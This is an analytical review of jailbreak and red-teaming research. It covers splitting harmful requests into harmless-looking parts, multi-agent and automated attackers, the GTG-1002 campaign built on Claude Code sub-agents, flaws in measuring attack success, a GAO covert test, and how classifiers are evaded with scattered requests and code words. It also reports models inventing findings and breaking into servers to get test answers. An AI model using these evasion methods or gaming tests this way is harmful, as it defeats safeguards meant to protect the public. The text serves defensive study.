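These results are for written instructions that nobody tested in a laboratory, so the 38.8% does not measure how much closer anyone would be to a working result. The language model that graded the instructions agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons. However, it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted, and as Kaunismaa and colleagues say, one small mistake can ruin an entire procedure.

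The usual reply to the claim about assembly is that a second model can do the assembling. In Brown and colleagues' main experiment, the small model that assembled the answers scored close to chance by itself, so it did not already have the missing knowledge. But it only had to choose one of four options, which is much easier than working out a plan and noticing what is missing from it.

The programs in Sun and colleagues' study had to run and pass tests, so they come closer to real assembly. An unguarded local model that could not write them alone completed 262 of 491 with help from a guarded service. The other 229 failed because a part did not work or because the parts did not fit together, but the published count does not separate the two. Each task also listed the two to six outputs it required, so the local model did not have to identify the parts. A novice would have to, and expertise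 may matter most at that step. Software also favours the attacker, who can run a program and see at once whether it works.

A second model that is good enough to assemble a guarded model's answers may not need them. Brown and colleagues repeated their test with stronger open-weight models. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5's help, but 85% with help from Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5's help, though its low starting score was partly due to its own refusals. A guarded model's answers may therefore add less as open-weight models improve, which would weaken the case against the guarded model without making attackers any less capable.

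The objection also assumes an attacker without expertise. Brown and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a cyber-espionage campaign whose operators divided intrusions into individually plausible requests. People who already know how the parts fit together can still save time by having a model produce them. The GAO's investigators were in a similar position, since they also used their own experience. Brown and colleagues also cite the soldier who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions instead of asking how to build a bomb. His case shows that real attackers do split up their requests, but not that he needed the answers.

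A controlled trial with novices could show how far the assembly objection holds. Participants would attempt a harmless task of comparable difficulty and be judged on whether the result worked. One group would have ordinary reference sources, a second would also have an open-weight model, and a third would have both plus a guarded model that answered only the separate parts. If the third group did no better than the second, the guarded model would be adding little. A fourth group would receive a complete and correct set of parts but no model, and a fifth would receive the same parts and an open-weight model. If the fourth group failed and the fifth succeeded, then assembly is the obstacle for novices, and a second model can remove it.

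## Using several AI agents or models to attack another

Besides combining the answers, a second model can write an attacker's messages, read the replies and decide what to try next. "Multi-agent" covers several such arrangements, which differ in what the extra models do and what a defender might notice.

### Three arrangements, and a different kind of attack

In the simplest arrangement, one model attacks another through conversation. The attacking model receives a goal, sends a message, reads the reply and revises its approach. The survey *Safeguarding large language models* describes PAIR, an early method of this kind, as more than ten thousand times as efficient as earlier methods such as automated searches for character strings that jailbreak a model. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports that for 97.14% of its harmful test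 requests, at least one pairing of an attacking reasoning model with a target produced an answer rated maximally harmful. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to 90% of the requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%.

The target can also be an agent with tools, and the attack then succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, built an automated attacker and ran it on 176 scenarios against agents that could browse the web and send e-mail. According to Digital Trends' *Researchers expose a worryingly simple trick to make AI bots go rogue*, some models were twice as likely to complete a harmful task when the attacker spread it over several turns.

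A model with strong safeguards may refuse to attack another, but an attacker can jailbreak it first. In Scale Labs' *J2*, a person jailbroke several models and then used them to attack others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 93% of cases, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 91%. A jailbroken model can also attack a fresh copy of itself. The person therefore only has to overcome the model's refusal to help with jailbreaking, and can then use it to get answers to individual forbidden requests.

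Many agents can also probe a model in parallel and share what they learn, so that a partial success in one conversation becomes the starting point for the rest. The defender sees many short conversations, perhaps from many accounts. Apart from a claimed multi-agent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the clearest example of agents pooling findings comes from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, in which models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* relays an account that the models had set up a forum to exchange information, and built another after researchers removed it. They were attacking computers rather than a model's safeguards, so it remains unclear how much pooling helps with jailbreaks.

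Attackers can divide a task between models, using a less guarded one for the parts that a guarded one refuses. The less guarded model does not have to persuade the other, unlike an attacking model that argues with its target. Jones and colleagues found that this division of labour helped to produce deliberately flawed code, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets. They conclude that developers should test models in combination as well as singly.

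In all three arrangements the attacker uses the extra models, whereas in attacks that spread between the agents of a target system, the agents belong to the victim. If a company has one agent that reads e-mail and another that updates customer records, an instruction hidden in an e-mail may get into the first agent's notes and from there to the second agent. This is a prompt injection, and the attacker may need no AI to carry it out. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the usual remedy as an instruction hierarchy, in which developers train a model to rank instructions by where they come from, with text returned by tools below instructions from the user and the developer. That ranking does little against a jailbreak in which the harmful request comes from the user and conflicts with no one else's instructions.

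### What automation changes

A simple calculation shows how automation affects the cost of an attack. Suppose each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. Each attempt also has a probability $d$ of getting the account banned, and a new account costs $a$. If attempts are independent, the expected cost of one success is

$$\frac{c + a\,d}{p}$$

In an invented example, each attempt costs a person one dollar in time and a program one cent, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Without bans, a success costs the person $1,000 and the program's owner $10, on average. If one attempt in fifty leads to a ban and a new account costs $5, those figures rise to $1,100 and $110. Bans add only 10% to the cost of the manual attack but make the automated one eleven times as expensive. When attempts are nearly free, a developer therefore gains a good deal from detecting attackers and making new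 accounts hard to get.

Raising the refusal rate still helps, because it lowers $p$ for every attacker. FAR.AI's cost estimates for a universal jailbreak differed more than fortyfold between models, which suggests that safeguards can make a large difference even to automated attackers.

Attempts are rarely independent, however, since an attacking model can learn from its failures. Wallace and colleagues gave a model a fixed number of tries at making another model break its developer's instructions. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see how earlier tries had gone than when it made the same number of separate tries, and the advantage grew with the number of tries.

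Automation also makes it easier to keep attacking. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), an OpenAI researcher says that the company's attacking model, GPT-Red, works through variations of a successful attack far more persistently than a human tester. In the tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped after one success, and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew because its own safety training took effect. Grok 3 Mini kept prompting its target for more. Persistent attacks can still fail. The security start-up Codewall claims that its agent spent 28 rounds trying to manipulate a recruiting company's voice agent, whose guardrails held. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* notes that nobody has independently verified this account.

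It is harder to judge whether these attacks require less skill. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts, but their results depended heavily on the attacking model. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a maximally harmful answer for 90% of the requests. Qwen3 235B, also a reasoning model, did so for 12.86%, partly because it tended to reveal its own tactics. A model without extended reasoning got four such answers in 900. Specialised training may make up for a lack of general ability. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) cites trained attackers with only a billion parameters that succeeded against much larger models.

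These attacks still require human expertise. Hagendorff and colleagues refined their attackers' instructions through extensive testing, and in the Scale Labs work a person carried out the initial jailbreak. Once an expert has prepared an attacking model, novices may be able to use it, but neither study tested this.

Automation can also shorten how long a fix works. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model and a defending model together. Whenever the defender learned to resist one strategy, the attacker's success rate dipped, then recovered as the attacker found another. The attacker tried simple instruction overrides early in training and more elaborate deceptions later. An outside attacker would probably adapt more slowly, because OpenAI kept retraining its attacker against the defender and often let it see the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. The experiment shows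 that a model can find new attacks without a person suggesting them, but not how long a patch would last in public use.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Attackers have already used this kind of automation against real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including major technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

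The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It split each intrusion into technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents without revealing the wider purpose. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. The campaign thus combined decomposition with a false role. Anthropic's account doesn't mention any model with weaker safeguards. The sub-agents were all Claude, and they differed in the information they had, not in what they would refuse.

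Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved and required people who could recognize false results.

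Checks on individual requests had not caught the campaign, but Anthropic eventually detected it by monitoring the pattern of sustained activity. By then, some of the intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection.

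Some outside security experts doubted the claimed degree of autonomy. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the network addresses used, that would let defenders check the account or look for the same intruders. The 80–90% figure also depends on what counts as work, and is easier to accept as a share of the steps than of the skill. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which are good evidence of automation. But ordinary scanning software also works faster than any person, and the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools.

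Anthropic warns that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. The warning is plausible, but this case does not test it, because the group involved was well resourced and could build its own framework and check the results.

### Developers' own automated attackers

Developers use the same kind of automation to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* recounts that the company's early red-teaming relied mainly on people, including outside experts who examined its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Human testers work too slowly to produce the many varied examples needed to train a model to resist attacks. Automated testing may also find weaknesses that manual and fixed tests miss. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) concludes that it does so consistently, especially in multi-turn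 conversations and across languages.

Earlier automated attackers, including some that researchers used in 2025 to test defences for Google's Gemini, either relied on prompting or were trained for narrow goals in a few settings. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on a much larger scale, with about as much computing as it had used for the comparable training stage of its recent GPT-5 models. In each round, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making an agent leak simulated private data, and control of something an outsider could plausibly alter, such as one search result. It tries out drafts on a defending model and submits its best. Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for both resisting the attack and finishing its original task. If the defender were rewarded only for resisting, it could succeed by doing nothing. Training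 against several different defenders also matters, because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the finished model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it had trained against earlier OpenAI models and could test its attacks on the target before submitting them. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red also succeeded against a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

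OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks, which disguises an instruction as the target's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself, and that the training did not make it refuse more legitimate requests.

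If every attempt had the same independent 0.05% chance of success, or one in 2,000, an attacker who made 2,000 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But failures probably cluster, so some goals would take far fewer attempts and others might never be achieved. The rate also describes resistance to an attacker whose methods GPT-5.6 had trained on. Wallace and colleagues report that on strong attacks and types of task held back from training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

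All these results come from OpenAI, and they mostly concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. Jailbreaks are also harder to score, because a judge has to decide how harmful an answer is, whereas a program can check whether an agent deleted a file. In jailbreak training, OpenAI rewards the attacker for how close the target's output comes to the most harmful answer possible. That reward would largely miss decomposition, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, so a model could become very good at resisting GPT-Red and still answer each part.

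## How often these attacks succeed, and what the figures measure

Automated attacks and measurements of attack success rates both need a judge to determine whether an attempt succeeded. The judge's standard, the choice of requests and the number of tries can each change a success rate a great deal. Cisco's tests, which produced the 88% figure quoted at the start, show all three effects.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

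In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models (those with private weights) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single messages, 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Widely used benchmarks such as HarmBench, which covers 510 harmful behaviours, and AILuminate, which has more than 43,000 prompts, score only one reply to one message. Researchers at Scale AI drew attention to this gap in 2024, when people attacking over several turns got past defences that had held up well against automated single messages.

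Most of the models did worse over several turns. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single messages and nearly 25% of multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 18% to 73%. The five Claude models all failed on less than 4% of single messages, but on 11% to 16% of multi-turn attacks. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off had the highest multi-turn failure rate, 88%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest, about 8%. Nova 2 Lite failed on 34% of single messages, so it did worse than GPT-5.4 on that test but better on the multi-turn one.

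The differences among the more resistant models are too small to rank them. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, so GPT-5.4's rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points (at 95% confidence) if the attacks were independent. But each conversation contained nearly five attacks. If those attacks tended to succeed or fail together, the sample would be closer to 97 independent observations per model, and the margin could approach nine points. Even then, Gemini 3 Pro would be far more vulnerable than any Claude model. Claude Opus 4.5 (11.2%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (12.2%) would be statistically indistinguishable under either assumption.

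Cisco tested Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning and kept the rest of the test the same. With reasoning on, the success rate fell from 88% to 43% for multi-turn attacks and from 34% to 24% for single-message attacks. This is better evidence that reasoning itself protects a model than the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5. But it covers only one model, and xAI may have trained or configured the two versions differently in other ways.

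The attacker's tactics made less difference on average than the choice of model. Conley and Chang sorted most of the attacks into five families. Across all models, success rates ranged from 20% for Crescendo to 30% for role-play. Within each family, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

Cisco, which sells AI security, concludes in its summary of the study that protection has to move outside the model, and says the findings are meant to inform capabilities like those in its product AI Defense. That commercial interest does not make the measurements wrong, and an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found a similar pattern, with multi-turn rates two to ten times the single-message rates. Cisco also suggests, with much less support, that models with wide gaps between the two rates tend to come from labs that publicly emphasise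 capability, and models with narrow gaps from labs that emphasise safety. The new study covers only five companies, and the gap for Grok 4.1 Fast is either 54 or 19 points depending on a single setting.

### What retrying alone would predict

Sceptics argue that multi-turn attacks succeed mostly because they allow more tries. A short calculation gives a sense of how much extra tries could explain. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

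$$1-(1-p)^k$$

About seven tries raise the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 18% to 73%, and about ten raise the rate against GPT-5.4 from 2.7% to 25%. The table applies the same formula to nine of the models in Cisco's study.

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks | Tries the formula needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
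| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | No solution |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | No solution |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | No solution |

For several models, allowing five tries would bring the predicted success rate close to the measured one. The predicted rates are 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, 22% for GPT-5.2 and 88% for Grok without reasoning. An attacker who can keep adapting might well get that many tries, so extra tries could account for much of the rise in these three cases. With Grok's reasoning on, however, the predicted rate for five tries is 75%, far above the measured 43%.

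The formula treats every request as equally difficult, which makes retrying look more effective than it is. Suppose that 18 requests in 100 always work and the other 82 never do. The success rate is then 18% after one try and still 18% after seven. Or suppose that half of the requests have a 36% chance per try and the other half have none. The average is again 18%, but seven tries raise it to only 48%, whereas the formula gives 75%. In general, if the chance $P$ varies from one request to another,

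$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-P)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\mathbb{E}[P])^k$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over requests. The easy requests succeed early, so the later tries go mostly to the hard ones. If Cisco's requests varied in this way, retrying alone would need more than seven tries to take Gemini 3 Pro to 73%. Otherwise something else must have helped, such as the attacker learning from earlier replies or the conversation making the model more compliant.

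How much the chance of success varies between prompts depends partly on a model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its outputs vary. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled a model's responses to 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for one try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied as the temperature rose. At a very low temperature, a model gives almost the same reply every time, so a prompt tends to work always or never, and repeating it helps little. Two systems with the same success rate for one try can therefore have very different rates after ten tries.

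Retries cannot explain the results for Amazon's Nova models. Extra tries cannot lower the chance of at least one success, but the rates for all three models fell by 26 to 35 points. The most likely reason is that the two halves of the study used different material. Cisco's team chose its prompts partly because they were known to succeed often, and it grouped the single messages by ready-made manipulations such as paraphrase and impersonation. The Nova models may be unusually weak against those manipulations. If so, the difference in material affects the other models' results too. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 18% to 73% could then be due to a mix of extra tries, the effect of conversation and a change in what the attacker asked for.

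Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction. That rule flags all three Nova models, which did better over several turns, but none of the Claude models, even though the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose fivefold. A limit on the multi-turn rate itself would be more useful to a buyer who wants to know how often such attacks succeed.

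### What the judge counts

A success rate is easy to calculate once somebody has decided which attempts succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, argue that researchers often compare these rates without establishing that they measure the same thing. In simplified form, a test with $n$ attempts reports

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i;P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is a request, $R_i$ is the model's reply, and the judge's verdict $J$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The quantity that researchers want to know is

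$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[s(R;P)\right]$$

where $s$ is the verdict of an ideal judge and $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of requests that matter. $A$ can miss $\alpha$ because the judge makes mistakes or because the requests in the test do not represent $\mathcal{D}$. A larger sample corrects neither problem.

Two accurate measurements may still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair. Comparing an attack that gets ten tries with one that gets a single try is unfair in the same way if the aim is to find out which method is better. It can be reasonable if the aim is to find out what a persistent user can achieve, so researchers have to say which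 aim they have.

Judging errors matter most when real failures are rare. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of harmless replies as harmful, almost all of Claude Opus 4.5's 2.19% failure rate on single messages could be error. The chance of such an error also grows with each reply in a conversation, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with each try. Suppose a test counts a conversation as a success if the judge marks any reply in it as harmful. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies, a model that never produced anything harmful would appear to fail in about 10% of ten-reply conversations. If the judge wrongly marks 3%, that figure rises to 26%.

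Similar inflation can occur when researchers take the best of several replies. If the same judge selects the reply and scores it, a single reply that it mistakes for a success is enough to count the attack as successful. A separate scorer might have selected a different reply. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the two arrangements in their repeated-sampling experiment. On the same set of replies, using one judge for both steps always gives an equal or higher success rate.

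Conley and Chang used verdicts that Cisco's testing process had already assigned and did not recheck them, so it is unclear how much judging errors contributed to Cisco's results. They advise against treating the rates as an absolute measure of harm.

A judge may also be right that a model complied and still count a useless answer as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) observed that most jailbreak papers claimed their methods were highly effective, often with success rates close to 100%. They found that existing scoring methods rated jailbreaks much more highly than people did. This was partly because jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make the model less capable, so its answers got worse.

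StrongREJECT, the benchmark they built in response, scores the quality of an answer as well as whether the model refused. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for its judge, which is itself an AI model. The judge decides whether the reply explicitly refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. One way to combine these into a score between 0 and 1 is

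$$(1-r)\,\frac{c+d-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, $c$ is the rating for convincingness and $d$ the rating for specific detail. A reply that does not refuse, but is somewhat unconvincing (2) and extremely vague (1), gets 0.125. A test that counted everything except a refusal as a success would give it full marks.

Neither scale measures whether the answer is correct. The judge is instructed to note errors in its reasoning but to give the higher score when in doubt, so a detailed, confident but false answer could still score well. Kaunismaa and colleagues' AI grader missed many planted mistakes. Checking correctness usually takes an expert, and in dangerous fields even an expert may be unable to test the answer safely.

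It is less clear how often multi-turn attacks get a model to comply but produce a useless answer. An attack in ordinary language may impair a model's abilities less than one that makes it work in encoded text, but models also do worse on ordinary tasks when instructions arrive over several turns. A careful comparison would count refusals and also score the quality of the final answers.

Judges who score one reply at a time may count no successes at all when an attack uses decomposition. Cisco's five families of tactics include splitting up information and reassembling it, but a success rate measured within conversations with one model does not cover attackers who combine answers from several accounts or companies.

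### Which requests, and which safeguards

Cisco's figures for different kinds of content suggest how much the choice of requests can change a test's result. Across the 15 models, 61% of multi-turn attacks in the category "murder" succeeded, compared with 4% in "bomb threats". A test split equally between the two categories would give a success rate of about 33%, while one with nine-tenths of its attacks in "bomb threats" would give about 9% for the same models. The category rates are imprecise because they come from only 75 and 54 attacks, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

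A single overall rate also gives equal weight to failures of very different seriousness. Cisco's single-message tests include attempts to obtain profanity, and its multi-turn tests include attempts to extract the system prompt. Somebody worried about biological weapons learns little from averages that include such attempts. Cisco usually ran only five attacks on each model in each category, which is too few to give a reliable rate for each kind of harm.

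Cisco's choice of prompts limits the conclusions further. Including prompts with a record of success is sensible for finding weaknesses and for separating strong models from weak ones, but as Conley and Chang acknowledge, it gives no estimate of how often harmful requests succeed in normal use. The three most successful manipulations in Cisco's single-message tests had success rates between 28% and 38%, and Conley and Chang recommend that companies concentrate on them first. That is a reasonable way to fix known problems, but a model trained against these manipulations could score better without becoming much harder to attack in other ways. To find out whether the improvement extends further, a tester would need manipulations that the developer had not seen.

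Cisco's tests also leave out the system prompts, content filters and other controls that a company might add to a finished product, because Conley and Chang set out to measure the models themselves. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it, but the study can't be used to estimate by how much. The tests may not have fully isolated the models, because someone who tests a closed model through its developer's service may be unable to turn off the developer's own filters.

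Testing a model with its classifiers off measures how well its refusal training holds up, while testing with them on measures whether a user can get forbidden material from the product. With the classifiers on, a low success rate may conceal a model that would fail easily if somebody found a way around them. Developers who pay bounties for defeating a classifier are testing the classifiers more directly.

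### The GAO's covert test

The GAO tested finished consumer products with their safeguards in place. Its report (GAO-27-108814) is dated 16 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, investigators used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used US platforms. They randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an economic-damage scenario, and ran one test on each.

Investigators got past the safeguards on all four platforms in under 12 hours each, but the GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The GAO does not say which result came from which company's product.

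Investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to assess whether the information would be useful, which is in one way a more demanding standard than a benchmark's. They concluded that the plans were largely viable, though IBTimes UK reports that the outputs contained factual errors. The investigators changed some checks for safety reasons and did not test every instruction, so their finding concerns planning rather than the likely success of an attack.

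That standard also makes it hard to say how much the platforms contributed. OpenAI objected that the GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and its analysis. The GAO replied that its purpose was to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. A test in which investigators use everything available is realistic for that purpose. The GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison with people working without a chatbot would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope.

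Four successes in four tests are also compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates. If each test had only a 47% chance of success, all four would still succeed about one time in twenty. The result is good evidence that persistent, informed people could often get past the safeguards on these products.

The GAO's result is compatible with a low failure rate for individual messages. OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests. If a safeguard failed on 1% of messages, independently each time, it would fail at least once in 96% of sets of 325 messages. One failure might not be enough to produce a plan, and in practice failures are unlikely to be independent. Even so, an investigator with 12 hours could be more likely than not to obtain something harmful from a model whose developer reports that it handles 99% of harmful messages correctly.

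The results apply to the versions available in spring 2026, which Homeland Security News Wire lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* cited safety improvements in the company's newer GPT-6 models. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced the 325 responses and reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives.

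The GAO did not independently verify that result. Even if it is accurate, a replay is a weak test of resistance to a multi-turn attack. The investigators could adapt their messages to the older model's replies, but a replay does not let them try something else after the newer model refuses. A fairer test would give investigators the same 12 hours with the newer model and let them adapt to its replies.

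## Classifiers and monitoring: how labs defend whole conversations

A model that handles 99% of harmful messages correctly can still fail somewhere in a long conversation, so developers use separate systems to check what users send and what the model writes. Anthropic has described its systems in two papers and several announcements. These systems work best against a single technique that would get the model to answer questions across a whole restricted subject, and worst against requests that a user spreads over several conversations.

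### From written rules to a working classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method that starts with a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content a classifier should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The allowed list matters as much as the forbidden one, because a classifier trained only on what to block tends to block anything similar. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and retrain the classifier.

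The researchers then use the constitution to generate training data. A model without safety training writes requests that cover each category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any accidental refusals. To vary the examples, the researchers translate and paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. An automated attacker adds new jailbreak attempts, some of them long or spread over several turns. The researchers also include a large pool of harmless text, collected from contractors rather than Claude's users, to reduce false positives.

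They train two language models as classifiers on this material. The input classifier checks what the user sends. They also train it to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, because the output classifier receives only the answer and could not interpret one written in code. After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system can therefore show answers as it generates them, though the user may see the harmless beginning of an answer that is later stopped.

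In training, the output classifier's estimate after token $t$ is

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $\sigma(z_t)$ is the score at that token, between 0 and 1, and the maximum is the highest score so far. The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. By then only the highest score counts, which matches how the system works in use, since it cannot take back a decision to stop. Starting with the maximum would make training unstable, because the classifier would learn from only one token in each answer.

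To protect the system, Sharma and colleagues leave out some details of the method, so outsiders can follow the design but cannot fully reproduce it.

### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. They spent more than 3,000 hours (the central estimate is 4,720) looking for one technique that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained more than six. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too high a rate for a product.

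Many of the more successful reports exploited the grading. An AI grader compared each answer with a list of points that an unguarded model's answer usually contained. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that happened to include many of the points. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error in the software around the output classifier, which let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

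The researchers then replayed a sample of the attempts against different combinations of safeguards. They succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against the ordinary model. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Even without classifiers, the success rates were low, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get them past the prototype.

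An improved version, covering chemical weapons only, used little enough compute and refused few enough harmless requests to be practical. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks, of kinds not included in its training, from 86% to under 5%. It raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, with a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In the paper, however, people attacked only the impractical prototype, and the practical version was tested only with automated attacks.

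Sharma and colleagues also argue that a safeguard can be useful without stopping every question. Making a weapon takes many steps, and their most successful participant obtained detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They offer this as an illustration rather than an estimate. It understates the chances of a persistent attacker, who can try a failed step again, ask a different model or look the answer up.

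Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, as a challenge with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants sent more than 300,000 chat messages and that four teams passed every level. One team used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that HackerOne calls borderline universal. The other two combined several jailbreaks.

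In a week of public testing, participants found the universal jailbreak that the invited testers had not. The results from the two teams with several jailbreaks are just as informative, because an attacker who needs eight answers does not have to get them all with one technique. A defence aimed only at universal jailbreaks can slow such an attacker without stopping them.

### Judging an answer together with the conversation

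*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in this design. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden request through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble them, so the input classifier found nothing to block. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer in code words. A paragraph about flour and sugar looks like baking advice to a classifier that has not seen the user give those words other meanings.

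Such disguises make the model less capable, by widely varying amounts. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions in plain language, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the difference that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation. A coded answer is much easier to recognise beside the message that set up the code. For the same reason, the classifier is well suited to detecting multi-turn attacks. The change increased the compute needed for the safeguards by about 50%, because a larger classifier now reads the answers.

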